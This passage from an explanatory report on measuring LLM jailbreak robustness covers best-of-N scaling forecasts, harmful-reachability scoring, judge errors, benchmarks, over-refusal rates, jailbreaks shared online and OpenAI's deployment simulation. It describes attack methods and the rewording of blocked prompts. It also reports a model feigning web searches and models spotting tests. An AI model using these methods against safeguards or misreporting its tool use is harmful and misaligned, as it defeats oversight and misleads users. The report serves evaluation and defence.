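With many levels of difficulty instead of two, the average can rise smoothly along a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large N, this happens when the density of requests with a single-attempt chance near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies such a tail of very hard requests. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original results. Every request succeeded against it within the budget, so it had no such tail, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

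A developer could use the curve to estimate what an attacker with more resources would achieve. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the result at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, and they were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. They tested extrapolation by a factor of ten at most. The researchers suggested that the method might eventually succeed on any request, but said that this needed testing with many more attempts.

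Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, reduced the number of attempts needed for a forecast. They estimate how p varies between requests from n attempts on each, summarise the hard end of the distribution in a number α, and then use

1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Their method's predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

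Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed exponent. He attacked five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 400 requests, and his longest runs made 10,000 attempts per request. The exponent kept growing, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after hundreds. However, Biroli measured how fast the failure rate, 1 − ASR, falls, while Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR). These quantities are nearly equal only when ASR is close to 100%, so the early growth is weak evidence against the original formula, but the later growth is stronger evidence. Biroli's own forecasting model has five parameters, which he fitted using at most 100 altered versions of each request. On two Qwen models, he forecast the share of requests with no successful attack after up to 10,000 attempts. His forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7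 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method.

He also offers an explanation for another study's finding that success speeds up after very many attempts. A test set contains a limited number of requests, and eventually only the hardest one has yet to succeed. From then on, the curve follows the repetition formula for that one request. He therefore attributes the apparent speed-up to the size of the test set, and in his data it came later when the set was larger.

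Biroli's evidence also has weaknesses. Most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to its weights, although he found the same structure in a smaller test with altered text. His main automated judge was also very unreliable. When people blindly checked replies from one model, they found that only 14% of those flagged by this judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. His forecasts held up under the stricter judge, but the success rates changed greatly. None of these studies supports a precise forecast far beyond the number of attempts already made. Developers face the same problem when they estimate rare failures across millions of conversations.

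### Measuring what a refusal hides

Instead of drawing thousands of answers, a tester with access to a model's token probabilities can add up the chances of the harmful ones. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call the total harmful reachability:

H_L(x) = Σ p(y | x), over every continuation y of length L that a judge labels harmful

An H_L of 0.2 means that harmful continuations have a fifth of the total probability under the model, even if the most likely continuation is a refusal. The researchers cannot calculate H_L exactly, because the number of continuations multiplies with every token, so they build a small tree. At each step, they keep the most likely tokens needed to cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. They stop after eight tokens, which leaves at most 256 continuations. Another language model labels each one as harmful or safe,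 and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. It counts the discarded branches as "unknown", not as harmful.

To include an attacker who tries several prompts, they take the highest value found:

GAS(q) = max H(x), over the original request and the q prompts tried

GAS stands for generative-attack susceptibility. The study tested four open models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, first directly and then with 18 known jailbreak templates.

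| Model | Harmful answers, greedy decoding | Reachability, direct request | Requests broken by any template | Highest reachability with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

On direct requests, all four models looked perfectly safe under greedy decoding, but Mistral's probability of a harmful response was about 50 to 100 times that of the others. With the jailbreak templates, the order changed and the Qwen models did worst, so a low probability on direct requests does not predict resistance to jailbreaks.

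To test whether the tree reflected real behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with the 18 templates, sampled 100 answers to each combination and used a different model to judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request, instead of a random one, raised the success rate by a factor of 2.6 to 7.4.

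They also used reachability instead of the judge's score to prune candidate prompts in the tree search described earlier. The search then found at least one jailbreak more often on three of the four models tested, for example in 73.3% of runs instead of 64.2% on a small DeepSeek model. But reachability was a poor way to choose which prompt to submit at the end. When they used it for that too, success on the same model fell to 31.7%. The two versions of the search often found different jailbreaks, and together they succeeded in 81.7% of runs, though some of that gain may come just from searching twice.

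The method's main limitation is the size of the tree. Eight tokens are only a few words, too few for useful instructions, so the judge mostly recognises the start of an answer that seems likely to comply. If the two most likely tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, the tree includes at least 92% of it, but if they cover only 70%, it includes about 6%. The tree excludes any harmful answer that starts with the third most likely token. The method is therefore weakest at finding rare harmful answers, which matter most to an attacker with thousands of attempts. Mistral's 0.211 is large enough that a tester could have found the problem by sampling a few dozen ordinary replies. All the models were small and openly available, and larger ones may spread their probability differently.

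### Closed services

Companies that keep their weights private can take some of these controls away from users. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message showing that at least some GPT-5 models accept only the default temperature of 1. Anthropic offered prefilling in 2024 as a way to steer Claude's answers, but withdrew it with Claude 4.6, according to *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a post by the developer ProAndMax. According to Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking*, new API accounts using several of its newest models can no longer edit the context around Claude's recorded reasoning during a conversation. Anthropic says the rule is meant to stop competitors from training models on Claude's output, but it also limits how far a user can tamper with a conversation's history.

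| Test | What the tester needs | On a closed service with these restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Varied decoding | Control of temperature and truncation | Only the developer can run it |
| Prefilled answer | Control of the answer's first words | Only the developer can run it |
| Best-of-N | Permission to send many requests | Any user can try it |
| Harmful reachability | Token probabilities for many continuations | The developer can run it, as can outsiders if the service reveals enough probabilities |

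The prefill and decoding results apply fully to open models. For a closed service, they mainly show how much protection would remain if someone stole the weights.

Repeated sampling is the more immediate concern for a closed service, because fixing the temperature does not stop users from rewording their requests. But Hughes and colleagues mostly attacked models without the safeguards of a commercial product, and they switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. On a monitored service, thousands of slightly altered requests for the same prohibited information would give classifiers and account reviewers many chances to detect the attacker.

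## How attack success is scored and compared

A tester who reports that an attack succeeds 60% of the time has made four choices: which harmful requests to send, who or what judges the replies, how harmful a reply must be to count as a success, and how to combine several attempts at the same request. Each choice can change the figure severalfold, even when the model and attack stay the same.

### From replies to a rate

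Suppose a tester sends each of five harmful requests four times. A judge scores every reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (complete and usable help).

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she counts scores above 0.5 as successes, three of the 20 replies succeed. She can report this as a rate per attempt,

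ASR per attempt = (1/nK) × Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t) = 3/20 = 15%

or as a rate per request,

ASR per request = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t) = 3/5 = 60%

Here n is the number of requests, K is the number of attempts at each, and J(i, t) is 1 if attempt t at request i succeeded and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if any attempt at the request succeeded. The two rates rise to 20% and 80% with a cut-off of 0.25, and fall to 5% and 20% with a cut-off of 0.75.

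Most published rates are per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes the name "attack success rate" misleading, because the rate measures the share of the attacker's goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. To estimate how many harmful replies a given number of attacks will produce, a developer needs the rate per attempt. The rate per request better describes the success of a patient attacker who needs only one useful answer.

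The cut-off matters in real data too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 1,040 replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted, which is the rule Qi and colleagues used in their 2023 fine-tuning experiments.

### Requests that are not harmful

Some test sets contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 requests based on companies' usage policies. Models had answered 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. The researchers found that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The comparison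 had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found other faults in popular sets. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model's performance on that one topic counts many times. Another set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without giving any symptoms. AdvBench was nevertheless the most reused set in the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed.

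Souly and colleagues built a replacement, StrongREJECT, whose full set has 313 requests in six categories that all the major providers prohibit. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer in under an hour. This makes the replies easy to grade, but a reply could get the top score while giving an attacker very little uplift.

### Judges and their errors

The cheapest way to score replies is with a program that searches each one for signs of refusal, such as an apology, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Other testers use a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or give a language model written instructions for scoring. Human experts are slow and expensive, so most studies use them only to check a sample, if at all.

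The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that scores each reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. To test it, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks, had five people rate each one, and took the median as the correct score. The table shows how far some of the judges differed from people on average, and how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking (1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal).

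| Judge | Average difference from people | Match between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | +0.012 | 0.85 |

The phrase search exaggerated the jailbreaks' success and also tended to rank them in the wrong order, because some attacks stop a model from refusing by confusing it. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into a less widely spoken language. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

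Translation attacks can score well under a poor judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. Translation had a success rate of 96.0% according to a phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model given StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first among the attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

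Persuasion attacks had a success rate of 6.7% under the classifier and 52.7% under the StrongREJECT judge, so the classifier was not always the more lenient of the two. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for these replies, so they could not tell which judge was right.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In Wan and colleagues' review, only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model. If one judge scores whether the model followed the instruction and another scores whether the text could hurt anyone, they will disagree about an obviously absurd fake news story even when both apply their criteria correctly.

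### When successes are rare

Judge errors do the most damage when an attack seldom works. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. It reports nine real successes and about 30 false ones. The reported rate is 3.9% instead of 1%, and more than three-quarters of the reported jailbreaks never happened. If half the replies were harmful, the same judge would report 450 real successes and 15 false ones, and the error would hardly matter.

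In a real case, Wan and colleagues attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with optimised suffixes, using all 520 AdvBench requests on each. One researcher labelled the 1,040 replies under written rules and judged 48 of them (4.6%) successful attacks. The researchers also gave the same replies to eight automated judges. The last two columns below are calculated from the researchers' counts for four of those judges.

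| Judge | Successes found, of 48 | Other replies flagged | Reported rate | Share of flagged replies that the human rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 31% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 78% |

OpenAI's classifier came closer to the human rate than the phrase search did because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Most of the replies it flagged were harmless, but comparing only its total with the human total would have made it look fairly accurate.

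The errors also changed the comparison between the models. By the human labels, the attack worked about equally well on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). OpenAI's classifier gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed Llama 3's fake news and fake reviews. A paper that used only one of these classifiers could have declared either model safer, depending on which it chose. The human labels came from one person and are more a reference point than the truth, but the phrase search also counted as refusals 32 of the 34 extra Llama 3 replies that OpenAI's classifier flagged.

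The more attempts a tester makes at each request, the more likely a judge is to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, a tester who makes 100 attempts at each request will record a success on 63% of requests against a model that never gives a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The phrase search reported success on 100% of requests, the trained classifier on 80% and the StrongREJECT judge on 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. By that count, repetition alone did get harmful answers from the model, but on less than half as many requests as the phrase search reported.

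### Compliance without useful help

Even a perfect judge of compliance would not measure the quality of the answer. Few testers can check instructions for a weapon, and nobody should try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used instructions or fine-tuning to stop Llama 3.1 models from answering mathematics or biology questions, then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about topics the model already refused to discuss, such as bombs. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they kept only those the model could still solve after they replaced the bombs with unicorns.

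They define the tax as the share of the model's accuracy that an attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy without refusal training

Only questions that the jailbroken model answered count towards the second figure. The tax therefore measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack gets an answer, and an attacker cares about both. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems when it isn't prevented from answering. One attack gets answers to 95% of the questions, but only 9% of those answers are right, a tax of 90%. Another gets answers to 60% of the questions, and 85% of those are right, a tax of 6%. The first attack has the higher success rate but yields correct answers to only about 9% of all the questions, compared with 51% for the second.

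Real attacks differed by about that much in their effect on accuracy. PAIR and tree search reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking reduced it only slightly. The best attacks recovered almost all of the original accuracy, so the refusal training cannot have destroyed the model's mathematical ability.

Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024 on schoolwork and multiple-choice questions, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well a jailbroken current model would help with a long project. But later results vary just as widely. The formula gives a tax of 34% for one attack and 56% for the other in Cunningham and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4. It gives less than 1% for the best attack that OpenAI's automated search found on GPT-5.6, so a developer can't count on jailbroken answers being bad.

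Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried to judge the correctness of harmful answers directly. Their system, SEAV, breaks a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, works out how the steps depend on one another, and scores whether someone could follow the result. They tested it on 154 replies in which models, instead of refusing, gave deliberately wrong answers that looked harmful. Five existing ways of judging counted between 57% and 96% of these replies as successful jailbreaks, while SEAV counted 42.2%. Of the five, StrongREJECT's instructions did worst because they reward an answer for being convincing.

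Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to recheck replies that four public benchmarks had labelled as successes. It rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the samples from three of them, and none from the fourth. No expert determined whether SEAV or the original labels were right where they disagreed. On 262 replies with clear human labels, SEAV matched those labels 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0%, so checking facts did not improve agreement with people. SEAV also costs about $200 per 1,000 replies and still accepts instructions too vague to use.

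A wrong answer can still be a failure of the safeguards. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests outright, such as those for a chemical weapon, whether or not its answer would work. A model that tries to help but gets the chemistry wrong has failed to refuse, and the same failure may be much more serious in a successor that knows more chemistry. Both the share of requests the model tried to answer and the share it answered correctly are worth reporting. Neither measures how much harm a correct answer could do, which needs a scale of severity.

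### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have the same flaw as comparing two drugs by survival over different periods. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, these figures don't show that the new drug is better. They set two conditions for a sound comparison. "Conceptual coherence" requires the two rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, with the same kind of attacker, goals and rule for combining attempts. "Measurement validity" requires the requests and the judge to measure those quantities accurately.

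Their main example of incoherence comes from the 2023 paper on the decoding attack by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, which reported 89% success on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for optimised suffixes. But the decoding attack was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the suffix attack on a single reply. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

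Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the decoding experiment to find out how much the settings contributed. A single reply had about a 20% chance of success under nearly all settings. Higher temperatures lowered that chance for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly higher for others, which matters over 49 attempts. In another test, they repeated plain harmful requests up to 50 times at a high temperature and got a harmful reply to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the 2024 comparison scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

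Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. One published attack scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge. The researchers therefore ask testers to report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, except in red-teaming that aims only to show that a jailbreak exists.

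Changing how many replies each attack can generate can also reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the Vicuna model, rewriting the request succeeded 64% of the time and embedding it in science fiction 32%, but the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 replies per request and the fiction attack only one. When both could generate up to five, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies does not fully explain the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

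Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that testers publish results for every configuration of an attack that they tried. Alongside the best and the average rate, they would report two further figures:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = requests broken by at least one configuration / all requests

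Nine versions of PAIR were run on 100 HarmBench requests, as were 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then makes the request in that code.

| Attack and target | Best version | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

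A developer who saw only the 17% for Llama would underestimate an attacker willing to try all 36 versions. The mean, however, depends on which versions the tester includes, and adding a dozen useless ones would lower it without making the attack less dangerous. Union coverage is another best-of-many rate, so the objection to the 392 replies also applies to it. Repeating the best version 36 times would show how much of the gain comes from variety and how much from extra attempts. The simplest part of the proposal, publishing the result of every version, is probably the most useful because it lets readers calculate whatever rate they need.

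### Shared benchmarks

If rates from different papers are so hard to compare, one answer is to test every model in the same way. MLCommons, an organisation that develops industry-standard benchmarks, has done this for 39 models. It measures how often a system gives acceptable replies to ordinary harmful requests, applies a standard set of jailbreaks, and measures again with the same judge. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

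Resilience Gap = share of acceptable replies without an attack − share under attack

All 39 models scored worse under attack than without it. This is stronger evidence of a general weakness than 39 separate papers would be, because differences in requests and scoring rules cannot explain the drop.

The gap is less useful for choosing a model. A system that falls from 70% to 65% has a smaller gap (5 points) than one that falls from 99% to 85% (14 points), but it is worse in both conditions. MLCommons also removed the models' names from the results in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so customers could not use the results to compare products. The test is static, so developers can train against it. In a February 2026 methods paper, MLCommons warned that a judge's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on particular kinds of attack, much as Chouldechova and colleagues had argued.

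Shared tests can still establish large differences. Under all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges, removing the refusal direction from a model's weights scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than optimised suffixes. The judges disagreed only about gaps of a few points between the two Llama models. Judge error is also unlikely to explain the hundredfold spread in jailbreak costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard, where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. A gap of two or three points between neighbours in a ranking is much less reliable, even before accounting for the number of requests in the test.

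A ranking also holds only for the kind of attack in the test. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several turns. From single-message to multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Most standard benchmarks, including the one from MLCommons, use single messages.

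### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would rank as the safest if attack success were the only measure. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, such as a request for a plan to repeat a crime and one for a historical account of it. Experienced red-teamers wrote the more than 1,010 harmful requests, which cover weapons, political violence and crime. Each comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful information in the reply. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. A reply with three "yes" answers out of six scores 50, and the tested model's risk score is its average over all the harmful requests. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests it declines.

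| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

The five models date from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, but its lead over o3 was about as large as the margin of error, and it refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as o3. Claude 3.5 Haiku had higher risk and over-refusal scores than Claude 4 Opus, so a model that refuses more is not always safer. The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so an over-refusal score of 21% does not mean that the model would refuse a fifth of ordinary users.

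*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the design to 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings. Each harmful request again has a harmless partner, so testers can check whether a model that seems safer in one language recognises harm better there or just refuses more often.

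## Evidence from models in public use

Most of the attackers described so far were testers working for pay, for research or for a prize. Monitoring a model in public use shows what other people try to get from it, how they try and how often. But observers cannot choose who uses the model or give everyone the same requests, and they cannot count attacks that nobody detects.

Many people try to jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that people did it to explore the system's boundaries, to entertain themselves or to get information it had refused to give. In the survey, 168 men and 60 women said they had tried, which would be about a quarter of the users, based on the reported percentages. Criminals are unlikely to describe their aims in a survey, so the survey can't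 show how many attempts were malicious. The results still suggest that a service has far fewer dangerous attackers than jailbreak attempts.

### Jailbreaks shared online

People began posting jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, largely from users' own labels. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one jailbreak, but one Discord user refined and shared 36 over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out.

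Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A public collection therefore tends to miss jailbreaks while their users are still keeping them private.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, and 129 others, on three versions of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions that GPT-4 wrote based on OpenAI's list of forbidden uses. The table shows the share of attempts that got an answer.

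| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average, largest families | Best prompt, largest families | Best prompt, other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the questions included subjects such as political lobbying, where the March model answered 97% of questions without a jailbreak. It answered 5% of the questions on illegal activity, and the jailbreaks raised that to 52%.

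By November, typical jailbreaks from the largest families succeeded much less often than direct requests. When the researchers added a simple sum to prompts that no longer worked, the model refused to do the sum, so they inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. But small wording changes to the most effective prompts raised the best success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, so OpenAI had blocked known wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

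In the study, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole time. The three versions give only a rough idea of how long jailbreaks lasted. Most of those from the largest families still worked after the June update but failed by November.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used similar data to study how quickly a defence goes out of date. They considered the labels in Shen and colleagues' collection inaccurate, so they relabelled the jailbreaks they took from it, then added others from a website where users voted on them. The final set had 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut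 the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests.

Public jailbreaks evidently changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. However, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. They also relied on votes on the website to estimate how often people used some of the jailbreaks, because privacy restrictions kept them from studying a provider's traffic directly.

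In *PrompTrend*, a successor study, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found far fewer successful jailbreaks. They collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord. They altered each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They classed 2.0% of the trials as jailbreaks, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

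This does not mean that shared jailbreaks became 30 times less effective in two years, because the researchers used different requests and scoring rules from Shen and colleagues, and many of the 71 alterations may have spoiled a prompt that worked. They also classed 44.9% of replies as neutral, meaning neither clearly refusing nor clearly complying, so a judge that counted some of these as compliance could have reported a much higher success rate. The study is an unreviewed preprint that tested models at one point in time. It suggests that jailbreaks copied from a forum rarely worked on leading models by 2025, but doesn't show what a skilled user could do by revising one.

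### Replaying ordinary conversations

Developers can study user conversations that outside researchers can't see. OpenAI uses them to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

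If X is the new model and Y the old one, the forecast for a category of misbehaviour c is

r_c(X → Y) = replies graded as c / all replies generated

After release, OpenAI can apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the actual rates with the forecasts. It measures the error as the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast, so forecasts of half and twice the true rate both have an error of 2.

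OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The simulation's predictions of how often behaviours would occur had a median error of 1.5. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

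Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

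Replaying real conversations also avoids the problem that models can often recognise constructed tests and may answer them differently. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it classed about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of traditional evaluations.

OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. The median error of 1.2 reported with this forecast comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the results with its real behavior. This comparison tests the simulation, but not whether people will use GPT-5.6 Sol differently. OpenAI had also made a forecast for GPT-5.5, but later changed its methods too much to check that forecast fairly.

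These rates measure misbehaviour across everyday use and provide little information about rare, deliberate attacks. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A random sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

A larger sample would not necessarily help, because the data leave out many places where an attacker might be. The ChatGPT study excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It also excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through the API or the coding tool Codex. Someone planning a cyberattack could well be using one of these, and someone trying to hide has a reason to refuse OpenAI permission to use their data.

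Replaying a conversation also turns an adaptive attack into a static one, because the simulation stops after one reply. The replayed conversations leave out people who had no use for the old model but will attack the new one because it is more capable. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

Evaluators outside a company generally can't see its users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, but they can run a weaker version on public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. That is useful for a rough check on a company's claims, but WildChat consists of old conversations with ChatGPT and may work less well for other companies' models.

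### A real attack with a false context

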